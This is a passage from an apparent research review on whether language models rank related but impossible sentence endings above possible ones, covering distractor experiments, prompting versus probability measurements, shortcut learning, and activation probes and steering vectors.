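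The second experiment can't show whether long reasoning causes mistakes or whether already confused models reason for longer. R1's accuracy didn't change much when the researchers set the reasoning length, so its long answers may result from confusion. Opus 4 became less accurate as its reasoning got longer in both experiments, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

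The effect isn't universal. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on these questions, and when the distractors were computer code, it improved as the researchers asked for more reasoning. Longer reasoning also did no harm on GSM-IC, a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. The statements about weights repeat words from the question, so repetition, as well as relatedness, may have contributed to the mistakes.

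In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared related and unrelated distractors. They gave seven reasoning models questions from 11 existing tests, covering document search, mathematics, science, social bias and the use of software tools. They then added a random document, a random conversation or a text that an AI had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

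| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

The text resembling the question lowered scores the most in all seven models. However, the size of the drops depends partly on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. Their largest reported drop, 81%, was for a small 8-billion-parameter model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, that model's overall drop would be about 45%.

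The effect also varied by task. Text that resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also grouped the distractors by their similarity to the question, measured by the cosine between sentence vectors. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. But the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the texts written to resemble a question are probably concentrated in the most similar groups. Such a text may also suggest a particular wrong answer, which a text that is only related to the question doesn't necessarily do. The study is therefore good evidence that question-like material misleads reasoning models, but weaker evidence that relatedness alone does.

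Training helped more than instructions did. With the question-like texts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 24.6 on average, and a prompt designed to help it find relevant passages raised the average only to 25.0. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and receives rewards for good answers, raised it to 31.5. An extra reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

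### Asking a model directly

In these experiments, researchers did not ask a model whether a brake can give a car a parking ticket, which would be a different test from comparing the probabilities of two sentences. When researchers compare sentence probabilities, anything that makes "brake" a likely next word, including its relatedness to "car", directly raises the probability of the wrong sentence. In a direct question, the prompt contains both sentences, labeled A and B, and researchers compare the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". Neither letter is more closely related to cars. Relatedness could still affect how the model processes the question, but it no longer directly raises the probability of the wrong answer.

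Direct questions have their own problems, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, corrects for this by asking each question in both orders. Applied to the parking ticket, a model would be right if

$$P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{explorer is A}) \times P(\text{“B”} \mid \text{explorer is B}) > P(\text{“B”} \mid \text{explorer is A}) \times P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{explorer is B})$$

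Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when the explorer sentence is A, and 0.7 when it is B. It answers "A" both times but still counts as right, because it favors "A" more strongly when "A" is correct. The left side is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is greater than the right side, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

Early comparisons mostly favored measuring a model's word probabilities over asking it questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the correct choice after "The archer released the" was "arrow" rather than "interview". Across tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, probabilities usually did as well as questions or better. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude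 that a wrong answer to a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) found in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that the results of direct questions depended heavily on the model and the wording. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of four prompts. On pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the tuned version of Mistral was right 84% of the time with one prompt and 50% with another. It gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability 73% of the time.

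In the same study, instruction tuning changed the probabilities themselves only a little. On pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the base models were right 93% to 97% of the time and the tuned models 93% to 94%. The sentences in each pair contain the same words, so these pairs don't show whether tuning changes relatedness bias.

Larger models cope better with direct questions. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that the gap between asking a model directly and measuring the probabilities it assigns shrinks as models grow. The paper attributes the gap to the extra work of understanding a question and answering it in the right form.

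Some newer models do better when asked a question directly than when scored by the probabilities they assign to sentences. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on where the emphasis belongs in a sentence. For example, the answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" should be "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Small models did better when scored by which sentence they gave the higher probability, but Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% when asked to choose between the two sentences, well above its score by probability.

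Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasize words unless asked to, so both sentences are improbable and their probabilities are a poor guide. A direct question avoids this problem because the sentences are part of the prompt. To test the idea, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more when it was measured by comparing probabilities than when the model was asked to choose between the two sentences. The same explanation may apply to "guest" and "medication", which are also both unlikely in their sentence, although Pasternak did not test impossible events.

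A correct answer to a question doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) compared questioning a model with measuring its probabilities directly, using 21 open models. Both methods were accurate, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. A chatbot could therefore correctly deny that brakes give out parking tickets and still give "brake" too much probability when it writes.

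*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on direct questions about events. In one set of sentences, the person who catches a soccer ball on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. Eight students and six models sorted 120 such sentences into four levels of plausibility. GPT-5.1, reasoning at high effort, agreed with the students as well as they agreed with each other, with both values at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

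More reasoning generally brought the models' answers closer to the students', though Claude Sonnet 4.6 also passed the researchers' test for matching human agreement without its reasoning mode. The best model was right on only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences, such as the one about the hockey player. People also disagreed most about these sentences. A hockey player or even a ballerina can catch a ball, so these sentences test how plausible an event is, not whether it is possible.

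No published study appears to have asked current frontier models directly about the related but impossible sentences. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately left out questions, and Lepori and colleagues examined the internal activations of models with up to 13 billion parameters. A study that both questioned the same large models and measured their word probabilities could show whether a model that correctly rejects "medication" when asked still gives it a higher probability than "guest".

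## Understanding or statistical shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that usually gives the right answer but fails when it no longer matches the real task. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes an example. One test presents an argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then asks which statement is consistent with the argument, "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony." The language model BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than chance.

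Relatedness also fits this definition, since it favors the right word in most text but the wrong word, "brake", in the parking-ticket sentence. Whether a model that uses relatedness lacks understanding depends on what understanding means. It can mean usable knowledge, where the model contains information about what can happen and can use it in at least some tasks. It can also mean reliable application, where the model's output follows that knowledge even when other cues favor a different word. A student who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 but writes 54 in a hurry has usable knowledge without reliable application.

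The argument that relatedness bias counts against understanding comes from Michaelov and colleagues. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that understands events gives possible events a higher probability than impossible ones.
2. Language models fail to do this when relatedness favors the impossible event.
3. Their earlier successes may therefore reflect relatedness and typicality instead of understanding.

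Michaelov and colleagues state their conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. Early in their paper, they suggest that models may rely on these cues rather than on "actual world knowledge". In the discussion, they say that models rely on relatedness "at least in part". The weaker claim is compatible with models that also contain knowledge of what can happen. The failures are well established for base models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the dispute is about the other two steps.

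### What a sentence's probability measures

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues describe the probability of a sentence *s* as the result of what a writer wants to say, the message *m*, and whether the writer puts it grammatically, *g*:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

They compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Suppose that people write that "he" or "she" went to the store 10,000 times as often as they write that Cordelia did, and that one in 1,000 of those sentences contains this error (both numbers are invented). The ungrammatical sentence is then ten times as probable as the grammatical one. A model that reproduces this ratio may still have learned the grammar correctly.

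Both parking-ticket sentences are grammatical, so by this account the comparison depends mainly on *P(m)*, the probability that a writer would express each message. This probability differs from how possible the event is, because people write more about remarkable events than routine ones and don't always write literally. A model could therefore accurately represent which events are possible and still rank sentences by how likely people are to write them.

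This objection weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. Writers have no more reason to mention a brake handing out tickets than an explorer handing them out, and in ordinary text people give things to others far more often than car parts do. An ideal predictor of text would probably also rank "explorer" first, although nobody can check this by counting occurrences. Probabilities also carry information about what is possible. *Shades of Zero* found that they separated unusual events from impossible ones, and Hu and colleagues found that they also predicted people's likelihood ratings, even after accounting for word frequency.

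Such a measure can miss a distinction. Those ratings, for example, did not separate impossible events from inconceivable ones, although people told the two apart when they sorted the same phrases into categories.

Rejecting the first premise also weakens the case for understanding. If sentence probabilities mix too many things to count as evidence against understanding, then the scores of 93% to 98% on pairs like the teacher and the laptop are also weak evidence of knowledge. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* reaches a similar conclusion about grammar, that differences in probability alone cannot reveal what a model represents internally.

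### Mistakes on tasks where probability should not matter

Probability also affects a model's answers when only one answer is correct. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time if it was not. Its mistakes often replaced a word with a more familiar one, such as "Annabeth" for "Annathon".

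McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an answer given the question to two other quantities:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

In the cipher task, the first factor on the right reflects the model's knowledge of the cipher, and the second reflects how common the answer is as text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor is 90 times as large for the right answer as for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common in text. The wrong answer is then about 11 times as probable. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and how common the answer was could not matter. But neural networks seldom rule out an answer completely, so a wrong answer can nearly always become the more probable one if it is common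 enough in text.

A model can thus contain a good deal of usable knowledge about a task and still fail to apply it reliably. McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them.

In the same study, however, GPT-4 was right 42% of the time when translating into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% of the time with a rare variant of equal complexity. Someone who had grasped the general rule should do about equally well on both. So GPT-4's knowledge of the task was partly tied to familiar cases, and its errors did not arise only because other influences outweighed that knowledge when it chose words.

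Reasoning before answering reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. None of these tasks tests whether a model favors a word related to the context over one that is possible there, so they support the general explanation but not any particular claim about "medication".

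### What is left when the cue is gone

BERT no longer succeeded on the argument test once the cue was gone. The nearest equivalent for the cure sentences is to compare "guest" with "stamp", since neither word is related to the context. The English models still chose the possible word in 78% of these pairs on average. Relatedness therefore can't fully explain their successes, and the strong form of the shortcut argument needs something else to explain the rest.

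Typicality is the obvious candidate for a shortcut. Human raters found words like "guest" slightly more plausible than words like "stamp", so a model that could detect small differences in how typical events are could do well using typicality alone. But it is odd to call this a shortcut in the same sense as counting the word "not", because much of what people know about events is which ones tend to happen. A model that could grade improbable events this finely would have learned quite a lot about them.

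### Reading possibility from inside a model

A model computes its probabilities from activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. Lepori and colleagues looked for information about possibility in the activations themselves. They used the 70 phrases from *Shades of Zero* as full sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an airfryer", which is improbable, and the same sentence with "a sigh", which is inconceivable. For each pair they recorded the activations at the final full stop, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences over all pairs:

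$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right)$$

Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations for the two sentences of a pair. The average is a modal difference vector, a direction in the model's activations that separates one category of event from another. To classify a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by the vector, number by number, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the higher total as the more possible one.

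With only two activations per sentence instead of thousands, the airfryer sentence might have the values (3, 1) and the sigh sentence (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). If a second pair gave (2, 2), the average would be (2, 0.5). A new sentence ending in "guest" with values (2, 2) would then score 5, and one ending in "medication" with values (1, 3) would score 3.5, so the method would correctly choose "guest". (All these values are invented.)

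Each pair of categories has its own vector. To pick the layer, Lepori and colleagues repeatedly built a vector from four fifths of the *Shades of Zero* pairs and checked how well it classified the rest. They did not use the final test sentences to make this choice, so the vectors could not have succeeded merely by fitting those sentences.

They tested 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. Five had at least 2 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, which had assigned a higher probability to the related impossible word in most of the pairs that Michaelov and colleagues gave it. Averaged across these five models, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probabilities for every pair of categories, and sometimes much better.

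The most relevant result comes from the English sentences that exposed relatedness bias, such as scientific research funded by a "traveler" or a "microscope". The vectors separated these pairs well, even though the probabilities favored the wrong sentence. This is the best direct evidence against the strong form of the shortcut argument, which holds that models represent only relatedness and typicality. If that were true, an internal direction built from sentences about cakes and sighs should not rank the traveler above the microscope.

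In the six smaller models, the vectors did worse than in larger models. In one comparison, distinguishing probable events from inconceivable ones, they also did worse than the probabilities. Four of these six models are versions of GPT-2 from 2019, which were trained on far less text than the newer models, so the difference may not be due to size alone. Either way, the argument from these vectors that models understand doesn't cover the smallest models, which also show the bias.

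### Would a simpler feature be enough?

Lepori and colleagues also tried principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most. They computed these from ordinary Wikipedia text, without labels for what is possible, and used the *Shades of Zero* phrases only to choose the most useful component. A component chosen this way also did well on the sentences with misleading relatedness.

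This is a reason for caution, because in these sentences the possible ending is always a person and the impossible one always a thing. A program could get every pair right just by checking whether the last noun names a person, and the difference between people and things is large enough in ordinary text that a generic direction might well capture it. The vectors could succeed on these items for the same reason. Although the vectors come from contrasts like "airfryer" and "sigh", which involve no people, a direction that runs from abstractions through objects to people would separate both sets.

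Kauf and colleagues' sentences count against this explanation. The impossible sentence "The laptop bought the teacher" ends with a person, so a program that favors final nouns for people would choose wrongly. The modal difference vectors did well on these sentences, while the generic components did not. However, the two tests use different vectors, one separating probable from inconceivable events and the other separating improbable from inconceivable ones, so no single vector has passed both.

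Lepori and colleagues also tested a set of events by Goulding and colleagues (2024) that all have a human subject. They used a regression to estimate what share of people would call each event possible, based either on the scores from three vectors or on the sentence's log probability. For each event, they fitted the regression to all the other events. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B.

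| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Estimate from vectors | Estimate from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A feature for animacy would not help distinguish staying awake for five days from staying awake for five years. But the examples are a selection, and the comparison favors the vectors, which supply three numbers per sentence while the probability supplies one. The regression also learned from human answers where to set the boundary. These events also do not test cases where relatedness and possibility conflict. They make it likely that the vectors carry more than animacy, but they do not show what explains the results on the misleading sentences.

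Sentences whose possible ending is a thing and whose impossible ending is a person would settle this. In "The patient swallowed the ...", for example, "coin" is possible but has little to do with patients, while "nurse" is related but impossible. A vector that only detected people would rank "nurse" higher. If the vector being tested ranked the possible ending higher across many such sentences, while the model gave the impossible ending a higher probability, animacy could not explain the vector's success.

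### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a vector tracks possibility, the model might not use that information in its predictions. A model predicts "medication" before the word appears in its input, whereas Lepori and colleagues read the activations at the full stop. Their result shows that the activations reflect the oddness of a medication discovering a cure once the sentence is complete, but not that the same information was available and unused when the model predicted the word.

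They did try to influence that choice in an experiment they call preliminary, adding vectors to the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma normally wrote words such as "spoon". When they pushed it towards the impossible, it wrote "video game" and "snake", and when they pushed it towards the inconceivable, it wrote "smile" and "team". The effect was uneven, and Llama still had people hit a ball with a bat or a hammer when pushed towards the inconceivable.

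They measured how surprising the steered text was to the unsteered model. Surprisal generally rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as it had in *Shades of Zero*. But any strong interference with a model's activations is likely to make its text more surprising, and they compared steering only with no steering, not with an equally strong push in a random direction. They also steered with vectors that start from probable events, which did not include the vector that separated "traveler" from "microscope". The experiment shows that such directions can influence what a model writes, but not that models ordinarily use them to distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

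*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes stronger evidence from experiments on a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, yet researchers could read the state of every square from its activations almost perfectly. When they changed the activations to represent a disc as the other color, the model began to output moves that were legal only on the altered board. This links the information in the activations to a specific, correct change in behavior. No comparable result exists for possibility and relatedness.

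Grammar is a closer parallel. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe was better than sentence probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. It also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probability.

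However, the same probe did worse than the model's probabilities on tests of plausibility. Activations thus contain information about grammar that is partly separate from information about events, and the output mixes the two. This makes it more credible that a model could also contain knowledge of what is possible that is less mixed with other information than its probabilities suggest.

A gap between activations and output can also appear when researchers question a model directly. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, including contradictions such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model had to label each one coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labelled 58 paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on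 coherent and on incoherent statements) was 67% when the labels were reduced to coherent or incoherent. A probe of its activations reached 79% on groups of statements not used to train the probe.

Part of this gap may come from different thresholds for answering "paradox". The probe learned its threshold from labeled examples, while the model had only an instruction and leaned heavily towards "paradox". Lee also notes that all the coherent statements were control items, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the controls and the other statements. The study covers one small model, and Lee does not take it as proof that the model has a concept of impossibility.

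### People respond to related words too

Readers also find related words easier to process even when those words make no sense, as the smaller N400 to "painting" in the museum story showed. People plainly understand such stories, so finding the same sensitivity to relatedness in a model doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. This is a good reply to the claim that any model that uses the cue is merely matching patterns.

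The comparison with people excuses a model's use of related words as a cue, but it is less effective against the finding that models rank the impossible sentence above the possible one. People can correct their early response before they judge or speak, while a base model writes from the same probabilities that contain the bias, which makes its output unreliable.

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that psychologists interpret their tests using assumptions about people that may be false for a system that can store an enormous number of correlations. A good score that would indicate understanding in a person may therefore not indicate it in a model. Failures may also have different causes in people and models. If a person insisted that a stamp discovered a cure, we would suspect a serious gap in their knowledge, but a model may favor the same answer because of how its probabilities combine different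 cues.

The comparison with people is useful because it helps researchers decide where to look. People show knowledge of what is possible most clearly after they have encountered the word and had time to consider it. Lepori and colleagues read the modal difference vectors at the end of the sentence, so these vectors come closer to that stage than the probability of the critical word does. This may be why they give better results.

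### How the wider debate bears on the evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only on text could understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that such a system could do so in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 49% disagreed.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Their claim is about what such training can achieve in principle, so relatedness bias neither supports nor refutes it. On their view, even a model that ranked every pair correctly would have learned only form. Researchers can use the bias to study which patterns a model has learned and how it weighs them, but Bender and Koller's objection applies to any pattern in text.

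Mitchell and Krakauer take a position between the two sides. They associate human understanding with concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect that let people make robust predictions from little data. By that standard, the cure sentences reveal a real deficit, because anyone with a causal model of discovery could rule out medications whatever the topic. But they also ask whether correlations on a vast scale might amount to a different kind of understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call them shortcuts. It does make sense to call relatedness a shortcut, because we can state the task exactly and point to sentences where the cue gives the wrong answer.

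Beckmann and Queloz reply to the view that language models merely match surface patterns. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, representing facts about the state of the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts. For each, they describe internal mechanisms that could support it, such as the Othello model's representation of the board. They count a feature inside a model as a representation only if it affects what the model does. Such an effect has not yet been shown for features that track possibility.

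They also accept that the same model uses crude heuristics alongside these mechanisms. They ask which mechanisms handle a given task, not whether language models as a class understand. Relatedness bias illustrates why that is the better question. Gemma 2 9B ranks "medication" above "guest", but it also ranks "doctor" above "medication" in nearly all pairs. A single verdict on whether it understands discoveries would misdescribe one of these results.

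### Knowledge that other cues outweigh

A middle position is therefore that models have some usable knowledge of what can happen, but relatedness, frequency and typicality also affect each word's probability and sometimes outweigh that knowledge. The example with two weights showed how this could work, since fit affected the invented model's probabilities but "brake" was still more probable. On this view, the shortcut argument is right that models do not apply their knowledge reliably, but it is too strong if it means that they have no usable knowledge.

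This position fits the current evidence better than the claim that models have only shortcuts. It accounts for above-chance scores on "guest" against "stamp", for the failures when "medication" replaces "stamp", and for cases where vectors succeed but probabilities fail. But it is easy to defend after the fact, because almost any mistake could be explained by saying that something else outweighed the model's knowledge, so it needs to make predictions that could turn out false.

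Researchers could test whether a model knows what is possible or relies only on relatedness by finding the components through which "disease" raises the probability of "medication" and switching them off. If the model has this knowledge but relatedness outweighed it, the model should now prefer "guest" in well over half of the pairs, perhaps about as often as it prefers "guest" to "stamp". If it relied only on relatedness, its choices should become close to random.

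Strengthening the knowledge should have the same effect. Researchers could add the vector that separates improbable from inconceivable events just before the model predicts the last word of the cure sentence. This should make "guest" more likely than "medication", while adding a random vector of the same size should not. The vector should also make "coin" more likely than "nurse" in the sentence about swallowing, where a general preference for people would favor "nurse". Because the vector is added before the critical word, success would show that the model can use the information while predicting, not only after reading the finished sentence.

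If the vector classified the finished sentences correctly but failed to change these rankings, the middle position would need revising. It would then be more accurate to say that a model can recognize an impossible event after reading about it but does not anticipate that it is impossible. Such a model might still catch its own mistake when rereading its output, which a model with no knowledge of what is impossible could not do.
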